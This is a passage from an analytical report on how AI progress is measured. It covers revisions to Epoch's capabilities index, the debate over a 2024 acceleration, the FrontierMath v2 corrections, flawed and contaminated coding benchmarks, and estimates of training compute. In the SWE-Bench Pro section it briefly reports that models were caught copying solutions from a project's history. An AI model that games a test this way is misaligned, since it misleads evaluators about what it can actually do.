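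The December intervals showed that the weakest models' scores were very uncertain. Llama 2-7B's interval was 35 points wide, so its move of 3.9 points was small by comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5's new score, however, lies just above its old interval. The order of the leading models also changed. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in December and is a quarter of a point behind it in September, but their intervals overlapped so much that the December lead was already uncertain.

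Some of the differences come from coverage. For the December analysis, Epoch AI refitted the index with models going back to December 2021 and accepted some that had only three results. The September analysis starts in 2023 and uses the standard rules. Epoch found that adding the early models hardly affected the rankings, but it could still have shifted the scores. New benchmark results and the change in how Epoch treats different settings may also have contributed. The two tables alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

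Splitting one model into two had a bigger effect on the history of the best score. The December table lists one Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with 132.3 points. The September table lists a May 2024 version with 127.2 points and a September 2024 version with 132.7. The record for summer 2024 is therefore 132.3 in the December table but 130.0, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the September table. The difference of 2.3 points is about two months of progress at the pace of recent years.

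### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026 Epoch changed how it fits the index, replacing a frequentist method with a Bayesian one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that their colleagues Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry made the change. The old method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fitted best, and refitted the index on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty. The new one calculates how plausible every combination of values is, given the scores and some loose starting assumptions. A model's published score is now the average of its plausible values, and its interval contains the middle 90% of them.

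This lets Epoch estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another, which readers can't work out from two separate intervals. Epoch gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The equation for the expected score, the anchors and the unit have not changed.

When Epoch switched methods, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about 1 point on average. Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November, and the new method probably explains only part of this rise. An average of 1 point could hide a 3-point change in one model, but Bogaart and colleagues write that no frontier model's score changed notably in the switch. Most of the rise more likely came from new benchmark results for Astra or for the models around it. Measuring the method's effect directly would require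 running the September data through the November method.

The ECI scores of the strongest models depend most on how Epoch records perfect benchmark results, because those models have the most of them. The new method describes benchmark results with a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 but not 0 or 1 themselves, so Epoch records a perfect result as 0.999. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, drew attention to the effect of this choice, and the formula implies that it can be large. If a benchmark's results typically miss the expected score by 10 percentage points in the middle of its range, recording a perfect result as 0.999 instead of 0.99 multiplies by about 16 the odds that the model's expected score is 95% rather than 90%. Under the least-squares method of the original paper, the difference between 0.99 and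 0.999 would have been trivial.

The change of method also complicates a comparison with the trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI scored it at 174. Epoch's trend line, fitted to the September data, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 is 6 points above the line, or five months ahead of the trend. But the line is based on the September version of the index, and the score comes from a later one. If Fable 5.2 would have scored 3 points lower on the September version, as Astra did, the change of method would account for half of the lead.

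### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic has published results from its own version of the index since it announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The company says, in an explanation quoted in *Claude Mythos #3*, that it uses the same method but includes benchmarks that are not public, so its scores differ from those computed from public results. The extra benchmarks change the estimated difficulty of the others and the estimated capability of every model, so a score of 155 on Anthropic's version is not equivalent to 155 on Epoch's. Outsiders also have trouble checking Anthropic's scores. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to read them off a plot because Anthropic had not released a table.

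Ramez Naam, whose criticism of METR's chart the previous section described, tried to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. He found that Mythos Preview was well above the trend for Anthropic's models but not above the trend for the whole industry, because earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the conversion was meaningful. *Claude Mythos #3* accepts it but prefers the comparison with earlier Claude models, arguing that Mythos Preview has the same relative weaknesses on these benchmarks as they did. If the conversion is valid, most of the disagreement is about whether the baseline should be Anthropic's earlier models or the best models from any company.

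Estimates of progress also depend on which models are covered. In November 2026 METR investigated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to results for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Nobody can reproduce that difference from the public index, which has no scores for those models.

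### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best-known finding from the index is that AI progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024. Epoch has described this in two different ways.

The December 2025 analysis took the 17 models that had the highest score when they came out and fitted two straight lines that meet at a point. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast. Resampling the data gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for this ratio and of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Ho and colleagues had found a similar change in the same month with their earlier data, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from 8.4 to 16.4 points on the index.

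The September 2026 analysis divided the models by type instead. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set records within their type and another to the ten non-reasoning models that did the same, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

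The two accounts also fit their lines differently. The December lines have to meet, so they can't show a sudden jump, while the September account fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. Lines that must meet can fit such a jump only with a steeper slope or an earlier break. The Gemini 1.5 Pro entry probably also made the December account's break earlier, because it placed a high score in May 2024 that the later table moves to September of that year.

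Progress was also uneven within the slower period, which a straight line doesn't show. The December data begin with Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, at 104.0. The best score rose by 17 points a year from Gopher to GPT-4, faster than after the break, then by only 1.5 points in the 13 months before April 2024. The rate of 8.3 points a year combines these two stretches. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain (Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110), but Epoch says that its conclusions don't change substantially without them.

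The non-reasoning models behind September's line also improved unevenly. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the next record-holder, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11.1 points. Refitting the line without GPT-4 raises its slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and reduces the reasoning models' advantage from 2.2 times to 1.3 times. The size of the acceleration therefore depends heavily on one plateau and on GPT-4's starting score, whose interval runs from 121 to 130. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 121.9. GPT-4 should still be included when measuring the trend, because almost a year did pass without a much better model.

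It also weakens the case that reasoning models caused all of the speed-up. Non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in the spring and summer of 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that progress sped up in 2024 after a slow year, and that reasoning models then added a jump and a somewhat steeper slope.

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data in which progress was perfectly steady. It still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. They had set the method to report only ratios above 2, and the ratio in the real data was just below that threshold, at 1.95. The December analysis used a different check, which penalizes a model for extra parameters. Two lines beat a single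 line on that check in 80–90% of resampled datasets, so a break is more likely than not, but it remains uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the question more strictly. It fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, to each of four measures. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process, which penalises curves that overfit past data.

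On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the data best. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not name a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line was best. Epoch suggests that companies have been training their models for conditions unlike WeirdML's, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in trend.

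The three measures that agree are less independent than they look. The mathematics index shares benchmarks, including FrontierMath, with the main index. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models by trial and error. Epoch itself says that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### Is a point always the same size?

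Gaining twice as many points per year means progressing twice as fast only if every point represents the same amount of improvement. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If each point above about 127 represented half as much improvement as each point below it, the December trend would be a straight line.

Benchmark scores can't rule out that the acceleration comes from the choice of scale. Someone could compress the upper half of the scale, redraw each benchmark's curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The models would stay in the same order, but the acceleration would be gone. The intervals on the index are equal because every benchmark is assumed to have the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness.

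Replacing the S-curve with another shape for all benchmarks at once, such as a sloping line with flat ends, would probably change the long-run trend very little. Each benchmark covers only a short stretch of the scale, and the long distances come from linking many of them, as in the example with three models. The finding of acceleration would be in doubt mainly if the shape changes systematically as benchmarks get harder. This could happen, because the older benchmarks are mostly short questions and many of the newer ones are long projects, and there's no particular reason why scores on the two should respond to capability in the same way.

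The equation's fit provides some evidence. Ho and colleagues compared the scores it predicts with the real ones and found an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 for those with more than 40 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect match). But the compressed scale would fit equally well, so outside evidence is more useful. Capability on the paper's scale rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. A doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the index, close to the 5 that Epoch gives for the time of the launch.

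This shows that the two scales agree, but it supports equal intervals on either scale only if we assume that each doubling of the time horizon is the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that some tenfold gains in the horizon are much easier than others, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. The conversion between the two scales also depends on METR's original horizons, which METR has since revised.

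Another objection is that capability has several dimensions, which Ho and colleagues concede. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognizing places from images. Google's Gemini models show the reverse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who looked for the patterns that explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", was a mixture of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

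The mix of benchmarks in the index can change, which makes it harder to compare scores over time. If Epoch adds several coding tests, Claude models will probably rise relative to Gemini models, including old ones that nobody has retested. The weights are also partly accidental. If the makers of a benchmark publish its two halves as separate tests, it counts about twice as much, although the questions are the same. Ho and colleagues would prefer to fit individual questions, which would avoid this problem, but only total scores are available for many benchmarks. They argue that one number still predicts most scores well. This is a good defense of using the index as a summary, but a weaker defense of relying on small differences between models from different companies.

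The most direct objection to the 2024 acceleration is that it may partly measure how well companies have directed training at the tests. Researchers tend to write a new benchmark because the latest models have passed the old ones, and they aim it at what those models still can't do. Companies then train their next models on that kind of task. Time horizons come from the same sort of tasks, so their speed-up in the same year may have the same cause and can't fully confirm the acceleration in the index.

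Epoch's replies address part of this. It runs many of the tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, so companies can't shape the index by publishing only their best results. It accepts that companies can still train towards particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate some models. Researchers could test how much this matters by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, and by letting a benchmark's slope differ for models released after it. If the acceleration still appeared in both tests, it would be much harder to attribute to the choice of benchmarks.

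The evidence from 2026 is mixed. WeirdML, with conditions that companies had not focused on, is the only one of the four measures on which Epoch found no acceleration, as we would expect if this objection is right. In November, Epoch also tested six models on some of its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of them met its standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index. A single round of tests can't show whether models are improving at that work faster than before, but repeating it with the same tasks would.

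## FrontierMath: correcting a test after its scores were published

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly secret, and its results feed into the capabilities index. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that corrected or removed 42% of the original problems, and the same models scored higher on it.

### How FrontierMath scores an answer

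Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. A typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Epoch has published twelve problems and normally reports scores on the rest. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In the first version of Tier 4, this part included 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

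A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression. It can use up to a million tokens per problem and must answer once it has used 660,000. An answer earns one point if it matches the stored one and zero otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. A model that solves the problem as written therefore gets zero if the stored answer is wrong or if the question leaves out a condition that its author had in mind.

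### From a third of the problems to 42%

The original vetting missed many such errors. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were right. It promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 came out on 12 June, with these changes:

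| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The headline figure is (135 + 12) / 350 = 42%. A third of 350 is about 117, so Epoch changed about 30 more problems than it had flagged in May. It may have found more fatal errors, or it may have fixed smaller ones too. Only errors that cause a correct solution to be marked wrong would have lowered scores, so 42% probably overstates the share of problems that were impossible to get right.

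### How errors can look like a plateau

Suppose a test has 100 problems, of which 30 are unanswerable, and four models take it in turn. (The figures are invented.)

| | Share of sound problems solved | Published score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 28% | 40% |
| Model B | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| Model C | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| Model D | 98% | 69% | 98% |

The last column assumes that the models do equally well on the repaired problems. Model D can solve almost all the problems once they are repaired, but its score is 69%, only slightly above the previous model's 63%. Readers could easily conclude that nearly a third of the problems are still too hard for AI. The distortion would be even greater in an index that works with odds, like Epoch's, because on that scale the rise from 63% to 69% is only about a seventh as large as the rise from 90% to 98%.

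Something like this may have happened with FrontierMath. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many repeated runs to see which problems any model could solve. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, but Epoch had already seen all but one of these solved. Across all models and runs, 57% of the problems were solved at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch put the limit below 70% because additional runs were adding very little.

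Version 2 left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (also 57%) unchanged. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because models could still have solved some of the faulty problems and missed some of the sound ones. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for models in 2025 must have been faulty. Counting failures is a reliable way to estimate what models can't do only if the answer key is correct.

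### Scores before and after the correction

Epoch re-ran some notable models, including recent Claude Opus models, on version 2 and said it would soon add Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT Pro models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose for all the models while the rankings stayed broadly similar. We'd expect this if the errors had lowered every model's score by roughly the same proportion.

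Scores on the second version of Tier 4 were far above the records on the first. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro set a record on the first version by solving 15 of 48 problems (31%), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the second version and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compared these results with a score of under 10% that Claude Opus 4.5 had achieved "as recently as early 2026". That score apparently came from the first version, but the article doesn't mention a change of version.

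A rough calculation shows how much the corrections could have contributed. If none of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 was public, the 48 private ones consisted of 29 sound problems, 12 that Epoch later corrected and 7 that it later removed, which leaves 41 private problems in version 2. If a model's successes were all on the 29 sound problems and it would do equally well on the corrected ones, its version 2 score is its number of successes divided by 29. The upper limit assumes instead that it would solve all 12 corrected problems.

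| | Version 1 score | Estimated version 2 score | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% (15 of 48) | 52% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% (9 of 48) | 31% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) | 21% | 44% |

On these assumptions, Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.2 Pro is about 36 points, rather than the 57 between their published scores, and it is at least 22 points in any case. So most of the improvement is real, but a chart that joined the two versions would exaggerate it considerably. Corrections that raise every score in the same proportion also widen the gaps between models. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5 Pro grows from 19 points to 31 without either model improving.

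A second run gives somewhat different results even on identical problems. Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, once in the web app and once through Epoch's usual software. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same, so it solved eight different problems in total.

People who maintain charts built on Epoch's data need to account for the change to version 2. An archived copy of Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes a test of 300 problems and gives 11 June as the date of its last update, the day before version 2. Anyone updating such a chart can either replace the whole series with version 2 scores and drop the models that Epoch did not re-run, or keep the old scores and leave a visible gap in June 2026.

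### Two scores for the same model

Differences in elicitation had made FrontierMath scores hard to compare long before Epoch corrected any of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 contained two scores, one of at least 25% and one of no more than 10%, and the higher score attracted attention. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

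The settings are clearer for o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 32% of the problems on the first attempt, with high reasoning effort and a Python tool. Epoch measured 11%, also with high reasoning effort but with its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems. In OpenAI's run, the model's reasoning was extremely long, and it often caught and fixed its own mistakes.

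Both numbers can be right, because OpenAI's figure described what the company could get out of its model, while Epoch's was closer to what customers could get. It would be a mistake to compare a company's best result with Epoch's result for an earlier model and treat the difference as progress. With o3-mini, switching from Epoch's figure to OpenAI's would have made the same model appear to improve threefold.

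Epoch's own scores don't all come from the same setup either. In the October 2025 analysis, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, about 5% of the test, and it was the only model with web search. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because of technical trouble, but ran Fable 5 on the standard scaffold at maximum reasoning effort. Comparing those two models therefore mixes a change of setup with the change of version.

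Other benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that even on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that needs no elaborate tools, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

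### When to retire a test

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, already a corrected version of an earlier benchmark, rather than correct it again. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from bug reports in public software projects and graded a model's fix by running the project's tests. Many of those tests rejected valid fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Companies then widely used this set to report progress.

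In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

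The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve reliably. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could gain only about 3 more points. Auditing only failures mainly turns up errors that lower scores. OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, where it might have found tests that were too lenient.

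GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. This is contamination, meaning that test material was in the model's training data. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the entire six-month gain, although earlier models may have solved some of them too. Correcting the tests would not have fixed the contamination, because the models had already been trained on the material. The case for retiring the benchmark is therefore stronger here than for FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private.

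OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

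If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored more than about 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had caught some models copying the solution from a project's history. Errors in a test can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and we can't tell from the error rate alone which way a correction will move them.

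Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its coding index in June. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. OpenAI therefore had an interest in the test's removal, but Artificial Analysis had removed it earlier and for its own reasons. The replacement changed the order of the leading systems, whereas correcting FrontierMath largely did not.

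By October 2026, Epoch had started Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project meant to provide consistent information on benchmark quality, according to Elliot Stewart's *The Epoch Brief - October 8, 2026*. The project labels benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge. These labels are most useful to anyone following a trend if they include the version of the test. A verdict on FrontierMath from May 2026 would not apply to the version released in June.

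### What the correction gained and lost

Epoch was right to correct FrontierMath. On the first version of Tier 4, under the same assumptions as before, Fable 5 would have scored about 53% and GPT-5.5 about 45%. Both would have seemed far from solving the whole tier, and the gap between them would have been 8 points instead of 13. Epoch also made the scores easier to compare over time by giving the new version its own label, stating the number of changes and keeping the old version's page available.

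The loss mainly affects models that nobody can run any more. METR had the same problem when it changed its tasks. Epoch could recover part of the history without rerunning any models by recalculating old scores using only the 203 problems it did not change. Those problems might be easier or harder than the rest, so the recalculated scores would not match version 2 scores exactly, but they would compare every model on the same valid problems.

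The corrected test may not stay useful for long. Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, leaving about 37 private problems unsolved, and 88% on Tier 4, leaving about 5. Companies have released stronger models since. With so few problems left in Tier 4, one or two uncorrected errors there could decide which of two models scores higher.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a much harder test of 68 conjectures, all unresolved as of August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically, with a budget of $300 per problem. This eliminates errors from incorrect stored answers, although someone could still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Epoch could link this test to the old one through models tested on both, but with scores so close to zero, it would be hard to tell how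 far apart those models are.

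## Computing power: which models and which chips are counted

Forecasters also track the computing power that goes into AI, which Epoch AI calls the best available predictor of broad capabilities. Unlike a benchmark score, it has no ceiling. But developers rarely publish how much they use, and chip companies don't consistently publish how much they sell, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Published growth rates for training compute range from about threefold to more than elevenfold a year. This range comes partly from errors in the estimates, but more from the choice of which models to count.

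### Estimating the training compute of one model

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and estimate it in three main ways.

If the developer discloses the model's size, the estimate is simple. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training data, each parameter takes part in about six operations, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training software works out how to change the parameter. This gives

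training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists the model at 3 × 10^23. The formula is easiest to misapply to newer models, many of which use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Using the larger number in the formula would overestimate the model's compute 18-fold.

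The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that the company used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chips' combined peak was 7.8 × 10^18 per second. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, they could perform at most 6.4 × 10^25 operations. The article gives no utilization. If it was 35%, a typical value for large training runs, GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 90 days and 30% gives 1.8 × 10^25, and assuming 100 days and 40%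 gives 2.7 × 10^25. Epoch's figure is 2 × 10^25.

The range of 1.8 to 2.7 is narrow because it assumes the leak is accurate. The true number could lie outside it if OpenAI restarted the run several times, or if the 25,000 chips weren't all working the whole time.

When a model's training compute is neither disclosed nor leaked, analysts can estimate it from test scores. They plot scores against compute for models with reliable compute estimates, then read off the compute that matches the new model's score. Suppose (the figures are invented) that scores rise by 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that models often lie 6 points above or below the line. Six points corresponds to a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, so the estimate could be wrong by that factor in either direction. The method also tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, because better training methods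 let them reach the same score with less. Using such an estimate as evidence that more compute produces better models would be circular, since the method assumes that it does.

Estimates can also be badly wrong when outsiders misunderstand what a developer did. In 2019, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the energy Google had used to find the Evolved Transformer, a language model designed through an automated search. They assumed that Google had trained full-size models throughout the search. In 2021, Google engineers explained that the search had used much smaller models, which made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high even for an organization with average hardware and data centers. The same assumption would have made a compute estimate wrong too. Because the error came from an unstated detail of the method, an interval based on uncertain chip speeds or running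 times would not have covered it.

### From elevenfold to fourfold

In May 2018 OpenAI published an influential analysis of the largest training runs since 2012. It found that their compute had doubled every 3.4 months, which is 3.5 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of 11.5. Four years later Epoch, with a larger sample, found growth of about fourfold a year. Its estimates from May 2024 and later vary with the models and period they cover:

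| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs (OpenAI, 2018) | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | not given | 3.4 months |
| Notable models (Epoch, 2022) | 2010–2022 | about 4× | not given here | about 6 months |
| Notable models (Epoch, 2024) | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Notable models (Epoch, 2024) | Feb. 2022–May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 | 5.6 months |
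| Ten largest at release (Epoch, 2024) | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, after the 2018 slowdown (Epoch, 2024) | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models (Epoch, 2024) | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Frontier language models (Epoch, latest) | since 2020 | about 5× | 4–6 | 5.2 months |

The figures 11.5 and 4.1 describe different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much growth slowed. OpenAI followed the record-holders and ended its series with AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch treats AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master as outliers because they "single-handedly warp the trend". Including them makes growth in the ten largest models look faster before 2018 and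 lowers the estimated rate afterwards from 4.2 to 3.3. Very high points just before a break in the trend raise the end of the earlier line, so the later line starts from a higher level and rises less steeply.

Some of the slowdown is real, since Epoch finds strong evidence for one even without the two Go programs. Epoch suggests, though not confidently, that researchers before 2018 were using far less hardware than they could have, so they could expand quickly by using more of what was available, and that beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Its interval for the date of the slowdown is wide, from October 2016 to August 2019.

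OpenAI's trend would have been a poor guide to the models that followed. If training compute had grown 11.5-fold a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's database lists GPT-4, which came out that month, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fourteenth as much. That figure lies between the results of fourfold annual growth, about 1 × 10^25, and fivefold, about 3 × 10^25.

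Epoch chose its estimate of four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute after GPT-4 was released. It also tried to reconstruct what an analyst could have concluded in June 2020. By then, compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to March 2023 gives about 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the first rate and about 7 × 10^25 at the second. The choice of which models to count would alone have changed the forecast by a factor of more than eight.

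The data since February 2022 are too uncertain on their own to show whether growth in the computing power used to train notable models has sped up, slowed down or stayed the same. The central estimate is growth by a factor of 4.4 a year, slightly above the long-run 4.1, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8, or from a doubling every 20 months to one every 3.4 months. The upper end is as fast as the trend OpenAI found in 2018.

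### The rules for "notable" and "frontier"

Epoch counts a model as notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it is historically important, or it has significant use in a product. The database is missing some notable models, and Epoch has no compute estimate for others.

These rules can change the figures for past years. A paper may take years to reach 1,000 citations, so a model from 2023 can enter the 2023 sample in 2026. The newest models are more likely to qualify through a benchmark record or a popular product, and both routes probably favor large models from big companies. An academic model trained on a few chips may join them later, once it has enough citations. The figures for the most recent years may therefore start out too high and fall as Epoch adds smaller models. But big companies tend to keep their compute secret, which leaves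 out some of the largest models and pushes the figures down.

Epoch now counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The rule in its 2022 paper proved more sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. The new definition gives noticeably faster growth, and changing the cutoff from ten to any number between one and twenty makes little difference. If Epoch learns that an old model used more compute than it thought, that model can enter the top ten and push another one out.

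The language-model figure of 9.5 is high mostly because language models were small in 2017 compared with the largest AI systems and then caught up. Epoch dates the end of this catch-up phase to around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. After that, compute for the ten largest language models grew by a factor of 5.0 a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Its earlier estimate for the same kind of model was the same, with a wider interval. The 4.1-fold figure from 2024 covers the most notable models since 2010, so the difference between the two figures does not show that growth has sped up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) still uses the 4.1-fold figure. The largest training run that Epoch knows of is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. From GPT-3 to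 Grok 4's release in July 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 4.3-fold a year.

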